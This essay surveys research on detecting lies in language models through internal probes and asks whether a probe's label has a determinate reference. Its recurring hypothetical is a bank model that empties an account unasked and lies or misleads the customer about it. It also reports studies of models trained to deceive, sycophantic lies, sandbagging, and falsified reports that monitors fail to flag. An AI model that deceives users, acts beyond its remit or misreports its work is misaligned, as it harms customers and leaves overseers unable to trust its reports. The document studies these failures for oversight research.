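Some research on probes also calls for uniform interpretation. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose that a belief-like state should be readable by the same method whatever the subject matter, and they count a reversed direction as a different method. Suppose that high activity along some direction marks statements about cities as true but statements about accounts as false. A probe fitted to cities would then classify "account A is empty" as something the model rejects, and the model's lie would look honest. Herrmann and Levinstein cite Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who found in 2023 that the direction for truth seemed to differ even between affirmative and negated statements about cities. This standard concerns reading truth values across subjects and does not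 settle which objects a state refers to, so an overseer could meet it without choosing between accounts and their proxies.

### What the customer comes to believe

Deception also depends on what the customer believes. Her belief is still false if we give it its own complete proxy reading, since it is still true only if A is full. An ordinary misunderstanding, by contrast, can make her belief true. Suppose she calls account B "account A". When she reads the model's answer, she forms the true belief that B is full. The model has lied, and may have tried to deceive her, but it hasn't given her a false belief about any account's balance.

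A true statement can also leave the customer with a false belief. If the model empties A at noon and then tells her "Account A was full this morning", it may be trying to make her think that A is still full. That belief would conflict with what the model represents, although the statement itself does not. The conflict remains under a proxy reading too, but a lie detector that only checks statements against internal states would miss it. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three open-source models and found that some of them reliably deceive with misleading statements that are not false.

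### Translations that disagree about what is true

Proxy functions preserve the truth conditions of whole sentences, but Quine's stronger thesis allows rival translations that don't. As a crude example, suppose an interpreter reads every internal state, statement and belief as its own negation. The model then represents A as not empty and says A is not full. If every account is either full or empty, this amounts to representing A as full and saying it is empty, so the model is still lying. But A really is empty, so the statement and the belief the customer takes from it are now both true, and on this translation the model has lied without deceiving anyone.

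If the interpreter also treats acceptance as rejection, as in Massey's artificial example, the original verdict returns. The model denies that A is not full, the customer accepts the denial, and her belief is false. Without that change, nearly everything the model and the customer think is false under the negated translation. Herrmann and Levinstein would rule out such a translation, because they require belief-like states to be mostly accurate on questions the model should be able to answer. They compare this requirement to the principle of charity, the rule that an interpreter should begin by assuming that people are right about obvious things.

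If two translations passed every legitimate test but disagreed about whether the customer's belief was false, there would be no fact about whether the model had deceived her. That would matter to an overseer, but nobody has produced two such translations for a real language.

Goals face a similar problem because interpreters have to work out beliefs and desires together. Chalmers recalls that David Lewis posed the task in 1974 as solving for the beliefs, desires and word meanings of a man called Karl, given all the physical facts about him. A change in one of these unknowns can compensate for a change in another. Suppose the bank's model issues a transfer command and A's balance falls. The model may want A empty and believe that the command takes money out, or it may want A full and believe that the command puts money in. Different worlds would satisfy these two goals, so they are not proxy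 readings of each other.

The bank can show the model the new balance, and if the model wanted A full, it should stop. If it carries on, a defender of the second interpretation has to say that it misreads balances too, and will need another mistake to explain the next test. Lewis thought that we should attribute to people only the errors that we would have made, or should have made, with their evidence and training. By that standard, the second interpretation soon becomes untenable. But before any such test, both interpretations fit the transfer record, so the record alone is a poor basis for a label such as "trying to empty A".

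### Does the network represent anything as false?

In the bank example so far, the model has an internal state that represents A as empty. If language models have no such states, they can't lie under the working definition, however we assign reference.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, used LLaMA 30b, a 2023 model from Meta, to test two methods of reading a model's beliefs. The first method fits a probe to statements that people have labelled true or false. Probes fitted to statements about other subjects classified 81–83% of simple scientific statements correctly. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", they scored 37–41%, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original scientific statements and negated statements about companies to the training data raised this only to 53–60%.

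The second method, contrast-consistent search, doesn't need labels. It takes a statement and its negation and looks for a probe whose probabilities for the two add up to 1, with one close to 1 and the other close to 0. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes satisfied these conditions well but were only 50–57% accurate. Most had learned which sentence in each pair contained a negation.

These figures come from an old model, and Marks and Tegmark later built datasets to address the problem with negation. Levinstein and Herrmann also give an argument that doesn't depend on the figures. Let P be any property of a statement x, such as being commonly believed. The laws of probability guarantee that

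Pr(x is true and has P) + Pr(x is false or lacks P) = 1

so a probe for "true and commonly believed" can be just as coherent as a probe for "true". Labelled examples don't fully solve the problem, because researchers can only label statements whose truth is settled, and most of those are commonly believed. The two candidates come apart on little-known truths. If the bank's monitor had found the wrong one, it could mistake an honest answer about an obscure regulation for a lie.

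A probe's outputs can match the truth without matching what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine an investor who relies on an uncle whose stock tips are always wrong. The investor makes excellent forecasts by reversing each tip, but the uncle believes his own forecasts and buys stocks according to them. Similarly, a probe might extract the truth from a state that the network uses as if the opposite were true.

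For this reason Herrmann and Levinstein also require that the model *use* the state as a belief. In one of their hypothetical tests, a model must choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple on a rainy day. Researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model then recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that the representation was guiding its answers. The fourth standard is coherence, which requires, among other things, that rephrasing a sentence not change the belief a probe reads from it. A state can meet all four standards to different degrees, so there may be no sharp answer to whether a given model has beliefs.

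Some critics deny that a language model could have beliefs, arguing that it only predicts the next word. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that an investor who cares only about profit still needs beliefs about companies, and that tracking what is true may similarly help a model predict text. They conclude that whether models have beliefs is largely an empirical question. Goldstein and Levinstein also reject the critics' argument, as well as the claim that memorisation and shallow shortcuts fully explain what models do.

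A lie requires an assertion as well as a belief. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words need certain intentions behind them to have literal meaning, and that language models can't plausibly have these intentions. If so, the bank's model asserted nothing and didn't lie. Others think a model's words can get their meaning from people. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, argue that even a model's novel text may inherit meaning from text that people wrote, and *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* appeals to the intentions behind the system's design.

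The customer will think that her account is full whichever side is right. We could therefore define deception by its effects on users and ignore the model's internal states. Williams and colleagues consider one such definition, in which a model deceives if it persistently gives answers that users predictably misinterpret. But they point out that people who hope to detect deception from a model's internals are relying on a richer notion of deception, in which the internal states matter. Testing such a detector requires examples in which the model represents its own statement as false. *Did you lie?*, a study of lie detectors, reports that most models trained to lie for these tests don't verifiably believe the opposite of what they say.

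## How well do deception labels hold on inputs unlike the training data?

Researchers usually test lie detectors on lies they have set up themselves. They pick a question that the model answers correctly when asked plainly, then tell it to answer falsely or assign it a role. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, Bilal Chughtai and colleagues used such instructions to build a detector that many later studies take as their reference point.

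### The reference detector

Researchers gave Meta's Llama 3.3 70B the same statements of scientific fact with instructions to be either honest or dishonest, then fitted a linear probe to tell the two cases apart from the network's activity. They tested the probe on quite different material. In one set, the model plays a character who has a chance to lie. In another, it acts as a stock trader and decides whether to report that it used inside information. In a third, it deliberately does badly on some tasks. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, gives the AUROCs on these tests as 0.96 to 0.999.

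An overseer who sets a threshold may catch fewer lies than these figures suggest. The original experiment used a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary answers, and the probe caught 96% of the lies in the role-playing set. When researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute repeated the experiment for *Did you lie?*, they found that the released code had set the threshold from the scores of single tokens, although the detector averages its scores over a whole answer. With a corrected threshold, the probe caught 73.2%. The correction doesn't affect the AUROC.

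A probe with a high AUROC can still miss many cases of deception when few false alarms are allowed. *AgentDecept* (2026) tests probes on records of models that carry out tasks with software tools. A probe for falsified reports had an AUROC of 0.979, but caught only 56.8% of cases at a 2% false-alarm rate and 18.9% at 1%.

### Lying, or being told to lie

The two examples in each of the reference detector's training pairs differ only in their instruction, so the pairs fit the label "told to be dishonest" as well as they fit "deception".

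*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports results for five probes fitted to pairs like these. Four of the five scored above 0.95 on a new test set where the honest and deceptive answers were again identical and only the instructions at the start of the prompt differed. On the role-playing set, where the answers differ, none scored above 0.706. We would expect this pattern if the probes track the instruction. But the reference probe scored 0.964 on role-playing in Llama 3.3 70B, and the paper suggests that larger models may represent truth more clearly, so the instruction may not fully explain the results.

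Jayabahu built a small game that fully separates the two conditions. The prompt states a secret number, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model should tell an ally the secret number and a rival the other one. Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, with rewards until it deceived every rival in the test, and then fitted a probe for the secret number using only conversations with allies.

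With allies, the true number and the answer that the game prescribes are always the same, so a probe for one is also a probe for the other. Jayabahu calls this *perfect aliasing*. With rivals they are always opposite. Reversing the labels turns every correctly ranked pair into a wrongly ranked one, so

AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth

On conversations with rivals, the probe scored 0.006 for the truth and therefore 0.994 for the prescribed answer. A second probe, fitted to conversations with both allies and rivals, recovered the true number with an AUROC of 1.000. The true number was therefore still recoverable, although an overseer who trusted the first probe's label "truth" might conclude that the model had learned to hide what it knew. The second probe also had about twice as many examples, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating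 the two conditions.

The training labels did not determine which condition the ally-only probes would track. Two other models had learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the number was, and in these models the ally-only probes still ranked the truth fairly well, scoring 0.815 and 0.969. In another experiment, Jayabahu compared two probes on one model and one prompt. One probe was fitted on that prompt and the other on a slightly different one. Both were perfect on held-out conversations with allies, but on the same set of conversations with rivals, they scored 0.080 and 0.986 respectively.

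The game is artificial. The prompt states the number outright, so even the successful probe may be reading a stored copy of the prompt. When the model had to work the number out, none of Jayabahu's set-ups made it deceive reliably.

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found signs of the same confusion in a more ordinary dataset. Kumar told Gemma 3 models to answer factual questions falsely, but in 29–41% of the examples labelled "deceptive" the model gave the correct answer. Probes at two model sizes separated these failed lies from honest answers as well as they separated successful lies from them, with AUROCs of at least 0.998 for both. An overseer can't use such a probe to determine whether the user received a false answer. Kumar notes that the probe might still detect an intention to deceive, but thinks the matching scores favour the simpler view that it detects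 the kind of prompt.

### Playing a part and following the rules

von Klinski and colleagues looked for further rivals to "truth" in eight earlier probes, using models that played characters such as flat-earthers. They also wrote three tests that set truth against something that usually accompanies it:

- *Likelihood.* Examples earlier in the prompt reward false answers, so the model is more likely to give a false answer next.
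- *Persona's belief.* The model plays a character who privately believes, say, that 7 × 6 = 13, but who may or may not say so.
- *Compliance.* The model must put the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", breaks the rule and the wrong answer, "[11]", follows it.

Here are the AUROCs for five of the probes in Llama 3.3 70B, with true answers as the positive cases. The probe fitted to true and false statements is an earlier one that the researchers adapted to conversations.

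| What the probe was fitted to | Each answer after its own instruction | Both answers after the persona instruction | Likelihood | Persona's belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions (the reference probe) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Characters with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| True and false statements | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
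| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |

All five probes scored reasonably well in the first column, where the instruction alone reveals which answers are true. The reference probe fell below chance in the second column, where the instruction doesn't reveal this. On the compliance test, the probe fitted to true and false statements scored 0.105, so it ranked an obedient wrong answer as more truthful than a disobedient correct one about nine times in ten. The only earlier probe that scored above 0.5 on this test compared "Yes" and "No" as replies to the question "Are you being deceptive?", and it scored 0.000 on the test of the persona's belief.

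A large training set did not prevent this. The last probe in the table was trained on nearly 130,000 responses and had the lowest compliance score of the five.

### Style and template

Kumar's probes were almost perfect on answers in a neutral style. Kumar then told the models to write in one of eight other styles, such as a pirate's or a poet's. The probes' average AUROC fell to 0.485, no better than guessing, for the largest model (27 billion parameters), but only to 0.759 for the 4-billion-parameter model. Kumar suggests that larger models follow style instructions more closely, which overwrites the cues the probe relied on.

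Kumar then added examples in four of the styles to the training data and tested on the other four, where the probe on the 27-billion-parameter model scored 0.983. The paper presents this as a recovery from 0.485, but the two experiments used different layers of the network. At the second experiment's layer, a probe trained without the added styles scored 0.921 on the same four. So the choice of layer accounts for most of the apparent recovery, and the added styles for the last 0.062. Neither change addresses the failed lies, since a probe could learn to recognise an instruction to lie in any style.

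Another possibility is that a probe may be detecting the prompt's template instead of deception. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) fitted probes to lies about geography, science or history told by Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, with 12 facts in each subject. Each probe perfectly separated lies from honest answers on the two subjects it had not been fitted to. But every request for a lie used the same wording about playing a fiction game, and every request for an honest answer was a short direct question. Nyoma acknowledges that a probe that detected the game wording would have been perfect too.

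In a harder test, Nyoma transferred a probe to a different family of models and changed the prompt template used to elicit lies. The average AUROC was 0.821, so some signal survived the change of template. Because the model and template changed together, it is unclear how much of the drop came from each.

Nyoma also tried to rule out a simpler explanation, that a detector may respond to wrong answers rather than lies. One copy of GPT-2 learned to give correct answers normally and wrong ones after a trigger word, while another copy learned only the wrong answers. Nyoma scored each network by how much of its activity lay outside its eight strongest directions, and the first copy scored more than twice as high as the second when giving the same wrong answers. Wrongness alone therefore doesn't produce a high score, but the trigger word appeared only in the first copy's prompts and could have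 contributed. In the small Qwen model, honest mistakes also raised the score, so the measure may partly track uncertainty.

### Other kinds of lie

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested whether probes fitted to one kind of truth work on other kinds. They used five sets of statements: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds, and ethical claims. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes had AUROCs above 0.95 on the kind they were fitted to and transferred well to the other four, but they failed on two further sets, with AUROCs of about 0.55.

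The first of these contained sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear. The researchers asked the model a science or mathematics question and recorded its answer. They then asked again, adding that the user had, for example, a doctorate in mathematics and believed the answer was A. They counted it as a lie when the model abandoned its original answer for the user's.

For the second set, the researchers told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user now expects falsehoods, so the researchers counted the *true* statements as lies. A probe fitted to these examples scored about 0.28 on the five ordinary kinds of truth. A low score is unsurprising given the reversed labels, because a probe that had learned only to label true statements as lies would score 0 on those five kinds.

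von Klinski and colleagues would label this set the other way round, since they count a falsehood as a lie even when the model is playing a part. By the rule about reversed labels, any detector that scored 0.95 by one standard would score 0.05 by the other. Part of the disagreement about whether detectors work on role-play is therefore a disagreement about what to call a lie.

Ying and colleagues also compared chat models with their base models, which have learned only to predict text and have not yet been trained as assistants. They fitted probes to each version separately, using definitions, empirical facts, logic and fiction, and tested them on sycophantic lies. The probes scored 0.74 in the base versions of both the 70-billion- and 8-billion-parameter Llama models, but only 0.62 and 0.59, respectively, in the chat versions. Training a model to be an assistant seems to make its internal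 representations of sycophantic lies less similar to those of other falsehoods, which matters because the chat version is the one people use.

The directions of two probes can predict how well one will do on the other's data, if one measures the angle between them suitably. The ordinary cosine explained 56% of the variation in AUROC. Ying and colleagues got 98% by weighting it with the covariance matrix Σ of the test data:

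cos_Σ(u, v) = uᵀΣv / (√(uᵀΣu) · √(vᵀΣv))

Here *u* and *v* are the weights of the two probes. Weighting by Σ reduces the influence of directions in which the data hardly vary. Stretching the representation changes ordinary cosines but not this measure, because the changes in *u*, *v* and Σ cancel. But an overseer can't use the measure to anticipate an unfamiliar kind of lie, because calculating it requires a probe already fitted to lies of that kind.

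Kumar found that probes transferred even worse in Gemma 3. In the 27-billion-parameter model, a probe for instructed lies scored 0.147 on statements that contradict what the model appears to believe. A probe fitted to role-played deception scored 0.222 on the same statements, although the equivalent probe in the 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.854. Refitting the probes at the layer that suited the new data did not improve transfer on average.

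### False denials and honest ones

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) fitted a probe in Llama 3.1 8B to the role-playing set from the reference experiment. The probe scored 0.706 on the trader's reports about inside information, 0.874 on its replies when someone later asked it to confirm that it had used none, and 0.606 on deliberate underperformance.

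They then divided the training activity into its 100 principal components, the perpendicular directions along which it varies most. Using labelled examples of the new lies, they could pick 8 to 15 components on which a probe did much better, even though it was still fitted only to role-play. The training activity therefore contained the useful information, but the original probe had relied on other components. A language model could find some of the useful components without seeing the new lies, by reading the answers that scored highest and lowest on each component and rating how likely the contrast was to generalise. Using only the 19 highest-rated components raised the score to 0.881 on the trader's reports, but only to 0.662 on underperformance.

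According to the language model's descriptions, several of the components that transferred contrast denying or deflecting with giving details, and one of them might be picking up simple negation. An overseer could find such a component useful because liars often deny things, but honest people also deny things.

*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) studied false denials using a dataset in which a model claims not to know the answer to a hazardous question, although earlier questioning showed that it does. In Llama 3.3 70B, 125 of the 139 lies were denials of knowledge, whereas most of the honest answers claimed knowledge. A rule that only checks whether a reply denies knowledge therefore has an AUROC of 0.916 without using the model's internals. The paper also scored 1,000 random directions, and the central 95% of scores extended up to 0.926. On this dataset, an AUROC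 of 0.9 is therefore almost no evidence that a direction is related to lying.

The researchers built their detectors by asking the model to play deceptive and honest characters and subtracting its average activity for one group from its average activity for the other. They added characters who deny knowledge that they have. The detector built from these new characters and their honest counterparts flagged 88% of the lies and none of the honest claims to know the answer, but it also flagged 95% of the honest denials of knowledge.

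To hold the wording fixed, the researchers compared only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer", of which 78 were lies and 112 were honest. The three main persona directions scored 0.712 to 0.721, no better than the best random directions (0.733). The researchers then built another direction by comparing 60 questions the model could answer with 60 that nobody could, each followed by the same scripted denial. This direction scored 0.793 on the same replies.

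In a false denial of knowledge, the persona directions seem to track mainly the denial, and the new direction may track whether the model has the knowledge. The evidence about the new direction is weaker. The identical replies were answers to different questions, so the direction could be tracking some difference in the questions. It beat the random directions clearly on a Mistral model (0.840 against 0.755) and barely on a Qwen model (0.602 against 0.584). It did not beat them on a Gemma model, though that test had only 34 lies.

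### More data, or different data

If a probe fails on new inputs, the obvious remedy is to train it on more varied ones. Several of these studies tried this, and their results differed considerably.

| Change to the training data | Test | Without the change | With the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations with rivals added | Secret-number game, Gemma 2 9B | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Answers in four styles added | Four other styles, Gemma 3 27B | 0.921 | 0.983 |
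| Instructions to answer falsely added, and one more topic | True and false answers after a persona instruction, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.885 | 0.976 |
| 30 varied role-play questions added, in place of 30 similar ones | Five sets of lies, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.904 | 0.890 |
| A broader mixture of honest and deceptive examples | Prompted lies, median of about 30 models | 0.84 | 0.81 |

The last row, from *Did you lie?*, gives *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged as lies. The other rows give AUROCs.

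In the first three rows, researchers had already identified a rival to the intended condition and added examples in which the two differed. For instance, von Klinski and colleagues told the model always to give the wrong answer to yes-or-no questions, and labelled the answers by whether they were correct. Obedient answers were therefore false, so a probe could no longer succeed by tracking obedience. The new probe scored 1.000 on the compliance test, compared with 0.105 for its closest predecessor. In the last two rows, researchers added more varied examples without targeting a particular rival, and the typical result was slightly worse. In the last row, there were also large changes in both directions that are not visible in the median. The broader mixture raised the score for one Qwen model from 0.84 to 0.92 and lowered it for a closely related one from 0.95 to 0.82.

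Ying and colleagues had more success by combining all their datasets. A single linear probe fitted to every kind of truth and lie did about as well on each kind as the best specialised probe. The model therefore contains a direction that covers both sycophantic lies and ordinary falsehoods, although probes fitted to one kind had not found it. The training data for this probe included every kind of lie in the test, so its success is little evidence of how it would do on a kind that nobody has collected. The researchers recommend using the most diverse data possible and warn that "coverage is never guaranteed".

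The targeted approach requires someone to think of the rival interpretation first. In Gemma 4 31B, the probe based on the question "Did you lie?" was nearly perfect on all three of von Klinski and colleagues' special tests, but it scored 0.171 when true and false answers followed the same persona instruction. Something those tests didn't cover caused the failure, and the researchers don't know what it was.

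### Lies that nobody prompted

Overseers worry most about a model that has learned to lie in training. *Did you lie?* describes 13 models that researchers trained to keep secrets. One of them treats every user as a woman. When a user asks it to translate a sentence about going to the bakery into French, it uses feminine word endings for the speaker, but when asked whether it knows the user's gender, it says it doesn't.

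The reference probe had a median AUROC of 0.91 on prompted lies and 0.75 on the trained liars. Its balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.52, barely better than guessing. It also did little better than chance when the researchers produced the secret about gender by prompting alone, so the unfamiliar kind of lie was enough to make it fail. A probe that reads the model's activity as it replies to "Did you lie?" worked well on the prompted version of this secret but lost much of its accuracy on the trained one, which suggests that training had changed the signal the probe relied on.

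The best detector, a second language model that read the tested model's written reasoning, had a balanced accuracy of 0.82. The test favoured this detector because the researchers had kept only lies where the reasoning revealed the hidden belief. They acknowledge that this bias is hard to avoid. Showing that a model is lying requires showing that it believes something else, which is already a form of lie detection. Any test set built this way leaves out the lies that no existing method can uncover.

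The researchers created even these secrets by prompting a model to behave a certain way, recording the results, and training it to behave that way without the prompt. A model that began to lie because lying was rewarded might differ internally. Jayabahu did use rewards, but only to teach a model to misreport a single digit.

Many of the other experiments used models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, and it isn't clear whether larger models will be easier or harder to monitor. When the style changed, Kumar's probes did worst on the largest of four models. *Did you lie?* covers 31 models with up to a trillion parameters and finds that all four of its detectors tended to do better on more capable models. That result applies only to prompted lies, and the paper leaves open whether models trained to lie also become easier to catch as they become more capable.

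## When a label fails on new inputs, was its reference indeterminate?

A probe fitted only to conversations between Jayabahu's model and its allies ranked the secret number almost perfectly backwards when the model talked to rivals. A team that had labelled this probe "truth" could describe the failure by saying it had been wrong about what the probe responds to. Or it could say that nothing had ever made "truth" a better label than "the prescribed answer", so there was no fact for it to be wrong about.

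The plainer description fits this case. Once the fitting was over, the probe's weights determined its score on every possible conversation, including those with rivals. The team wrongly believed that high scores would go with the truth, just as Europeans wrongly believed that all swans were white until they saw a black one. We don't conclude from black swans that the word "white" had no definite reference. A few conversations with rivals are also enough to choose between the two labels, so the indeterminacy was never without consequences.

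In most failures of deception probes, the probe seems to have learned to track an instruction, a style or obedience instead of deception, and a new test revealed the error. But even if a team had a complete list of a feature's activity on every input the model could receive, and so could no longer be wrong about what activates the feature, it might still not know which human concept the feature expresses. Some philosophical arguments suggest that there would be no fact about which concept that is.

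### Mistakes and wider concepts

Suppose the complete list shows that a feature labelled "deception" is active whenever the model deceives someone and whenever it plays a character who says false things. The list would be the same whether the feature represents deception and misrepresents role-play as deception, or represents "deception or role-play" and is always right.

Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*, best known from Jerry Fodor's work in the 1980s. Someone glimpses a cow on a dark night and thinks "horse". If a thought is about whatever causes it, this one is about horses or cows in the dark, so it is correct. The same reasoning applies to any mistake, so a theory that defines a state's content by its causes implies that no state can be mistaken.

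Fred Dretske proposed that only the causes at work while a concept is being learned determine what it refers to. If a child learned "horse" from horses in daylight, then applying it later to a cow on a dark night is a mistake. Fodor objected that a cow on a dark night would also have triggered the concept during the learning period, had the child seen one. The same objection applies to a probe fitted to data without any role-play, because the probe could have been sensitive to role-play even though the data contained none. A defender of Dretske can reply that the researchers would have labeled role-play "not deception", and that the fitting procedure would then have adjusted the weights. That is probably true, but it relies on what the researchers intended rather than on the examples they used.

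Fodor's solution was to ask which causes depend on which. Cows set off "horse" only because horses do. If horses stopped setting it off, cows would stop too, but horses would still set it off if cows stopped. We could similarly ask whether role-play would still activate the feature if we changed the model so that deception no longer did. But both responses may depend on something else, such as the model's preparing to say what it wouldn't say by default. Removing that would remove both responses, and neither would depend on the other. Fodor's test would then point to this underlying condition rather than to "deception" or "role-play".

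### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke, an American philosopher, raised a similar doubt about arithmetic in 1982, drawing on Wittgenstein's remarks about following rules. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (1998) groups his argument with those of Quine and Putnam. Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks you for 68 + 57 and you answer 125. A sceptic objects that if you want to go on using "plus" as you always have, you should answer 5, because what you meant by it was *quus*:

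x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum you have ever done fits quus as well as it fits addition.

So far, this is like fitting a label to instructed lies. The question "68 + 57" separates the two candidates, and you were disposed to answer 125 before anyone asked. Kripke replies that your dispositions can't settle what you mean, because people are also disposed to make mistakes. Someone who regularly forgets to carry a digit means addition and gets it wrong. If his dispositions fixed his meaning, he would mean some other function and compute it correctly.

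Kripke also argued that a person's dispositions cover only finitely many cases, since some numbers are too long for anyone to take in during a lifetime. This argument is weaker for a language model, because its vocabulary is finite and its input has a maximum length. A complete list of a feature's activity would therefore be finite, though far too long to write down. Kripke's point about mistakes applies to models as much as to people.

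The averaging probe that Kramár and colleagues tested for Gemini works rather like quus, since it caught most attacks in short prompts but almost none in very long ones. We could say that it represents attacks and fails on long prompts, or that it represents attacks in short prompts and does fairly well. The researchers counted the attacks it didn't flag in long prompts as misses. They were surely right, because an attack is just as dangerous when a lot of text surrounds it. But that reason comes from what they wanted the probe to do, and they could not have found it by studying the probe's weights.

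### Who sets the standard?

A deflationist can call an alarm false if it goes off when the overseer didn't want it to, without giving the feature a meaning of its own. When burnt toast sets off a smoke alarm, we call it a false alarm because we bought the device to warn us of fires, not because the device mistook toast for a fire. One team might use a feature to catch deception while another uses it to find role-play in a collection of stories. Its activity during a flat-earther's speech is then a false alarm for the first team and a success for the second, though the teams may agree about everything in the network. If both have the complete list, calling the feature "deception, with errors" or "deception or role-play, without errors" makes no difference to what either team expects it to do.

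This reply depends on what the overseer's own words mean, and Kripke's sceptic can ask what fixes that. The worry is also practical, since research teams already disagree about whether a falsehood told in character is a lie. A team that had never thought about role-play may have no settled view, so it has to decide what it wants to be warned about. A deflationist can accept that this decision partly sets the standard.

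The deflationist has a harder time describing mistakes that seem to be the network's own. Suppose a feature is active when users try to trick the model, and later layers respond by making the model's answers more guarded. A user rehearsing a play activates the feature, and the answers become guarded for no good reason. We would naturally say that the model mistook the rehearsal for a trick, and this explanation doesn't mention an overseer. A deflationist can list the causes and effects, as Field does for the pilot, but the list doesn't include the fact that something went wrong.

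Theories based on function allow for error. A frog snaps at small dark moving things, including pellets that an experimenter throws past it. On Ruth Millikan's view, the frog's visual state represents food, because eating what set off such states kept the frog's ancestors alive. When a pellet sets off that state, the frog therefore misrepresents it as food, much as a heart that stops has failed to do what hearts are for. Training might give a network's features functions in a similar way. But if every lie in the training data came with an instruction to lie, a probe could reduce its training error equally well by tracking the lies or the instructions. We then can't determine from its past success which it is supposed to track, and that is the question that arises when the label fails.

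Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, look outside the system for what gives its outputs their content. They imagine that a bank refuses Lucie a mortgage because a neural network, SmartCredit, has given her a credit score of 550. Lucie wants to know what makes that number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank shows her a diagram of the network's ten layers and about 150,000 connections, which doesn't help. It then explains that programmers trained SmartCredit on millions of old cases, adjusting its weights to bring its outputs closer to human assessors' scores. With different training data, the same program could have ended up evaluating people's political affiliation or favourite films.

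Cappelen and Dever defend externalism, the view that content depends partly on facts outside the system, such as the causal history that links SmartCredit to those assessors. They think existing externalist theories are modelled too closely on human beings and need adapting to machines. An externalist account of a deception probe could appeal to the people who sorted the training examples. They meant to pick out lies, so the probe would be wrong to flag an instruction, even if every lie in the training data came with one.

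This verdict seems sensible for the probe's output but is harder to extend to the activity the probe reads. Lucie points to a neuron in the middle of SmartCredit whose output begins with 13,483 and asks what that number means. The bank insists it means nothing by itself. No assessor scored that neuron, and nobody sorted examples for the features of a sparse dictionary before training. So a probe's alarm might misrepresent role-play as deception while the activity it reads represents role-play correctly.

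A probe with determinate content can still be unreliable. If the Gemini probe's history makes "attack" the right label for it, that label is right even though the probe misses nearly every attack in a long prompt. The externalist can tell the overseer that these misses are errors, but can't tell the overseer where the next ones will occur.

### Newton's two masses

These theories look for a single correct label. Field suggested another possibility in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973), long before he became a deflationist. He argued that a word can refer *partially* to more than one thing, and his example was "mass" as Newton's followers used it. Relativity distinguishes an object's rest mass, which doesn't depend on its speed, from its relativistic mass, which is its momentum divided by its velocity. If v is the object's speed and c the speed of light, then

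relativistic mass = rest mass / √(1 − v²/c²)

For an airliner in flight, rest mass and relativistic mass differ by less than one part in a trillion, so Newtonians had no reason to distinguish them. They believed that an object's mass doesn't change with its speed, which is true only of rest mass, and that momentum equals mass times velocity, which is exactly true only of relativistic mass.

Field's rule is that a sentence is true if it is true on every candidate for what the word refers to, false if it is false on every candidate, and otherwise neither. For "mass", the candidates are rest mass and relativistic mass. A ball with a rest mass of 10 kg moving at 60% of the speed of light has a relativistic mass of 12.5 kg. "The moving ball has more mass than a 9 kg ball at rest" is true on both candidates, so it is true. The same sentence about an 11 kg ball at rest is true of relativistic mass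 but false of rest mass, so it is neither true nor false. Neither of the two Newtonian beliefs is false on both candidates, but the claim that both hold is, because no single quantity satisfies both.

In *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, Field makes the same point about "heavier than" before Newton, when nobody distinguished mass from weight. If the phrase had stood for neither relation, people would never have said anything true by calling one thing heavier than another. Field finds that hard to believe, and he knows of no third relation that fits better.

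Timothy Williamson, a British philosopher, defends a view that rules out this kind of indeterminacy. On his view, either the old phrase stood for having greater mass or it didn't, and whichever holds is a fact, even if nobody can ever find it out. Field accepts that the phrase either did or didn't, but denies that whichever holds must be a *determinate* fact. He thinks Williamson's view blurs a distinction that science needs. For example, Lorentz and Einstein agreed that no experiment could reveal whether two distant events were absolutely simultaneous, but they disagreed about whether there was a fact to reveal.

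### Three candidates for "deception"

Field's rule also applies to labels. Suppose that in every example a team has marked "deception", the model says something it represents as false, tries to give the user a false belief, and has been told to lie. None of these conditions holds in the honest examples. Each condition is then a candidate for what the label stands for. The last column of the table shows the result of applying the rule to four new answers.

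| The model's answer | Says what it represents as false | Tries to give the user a false belief | Has been told to lie | "This answer is deceptive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told to lie, it assures a customer that her empty account is full | yes | yes | yes | true |
| Asked plainly, it gives the correct balance | no | no | no | false |
| Playing a flat-earther for a user who asked it to, it says the Earth is flat | yes | no | no | neither |
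| After emptying an account unasked, it mentions only that the account was full this morning | no | yes | no | neither |

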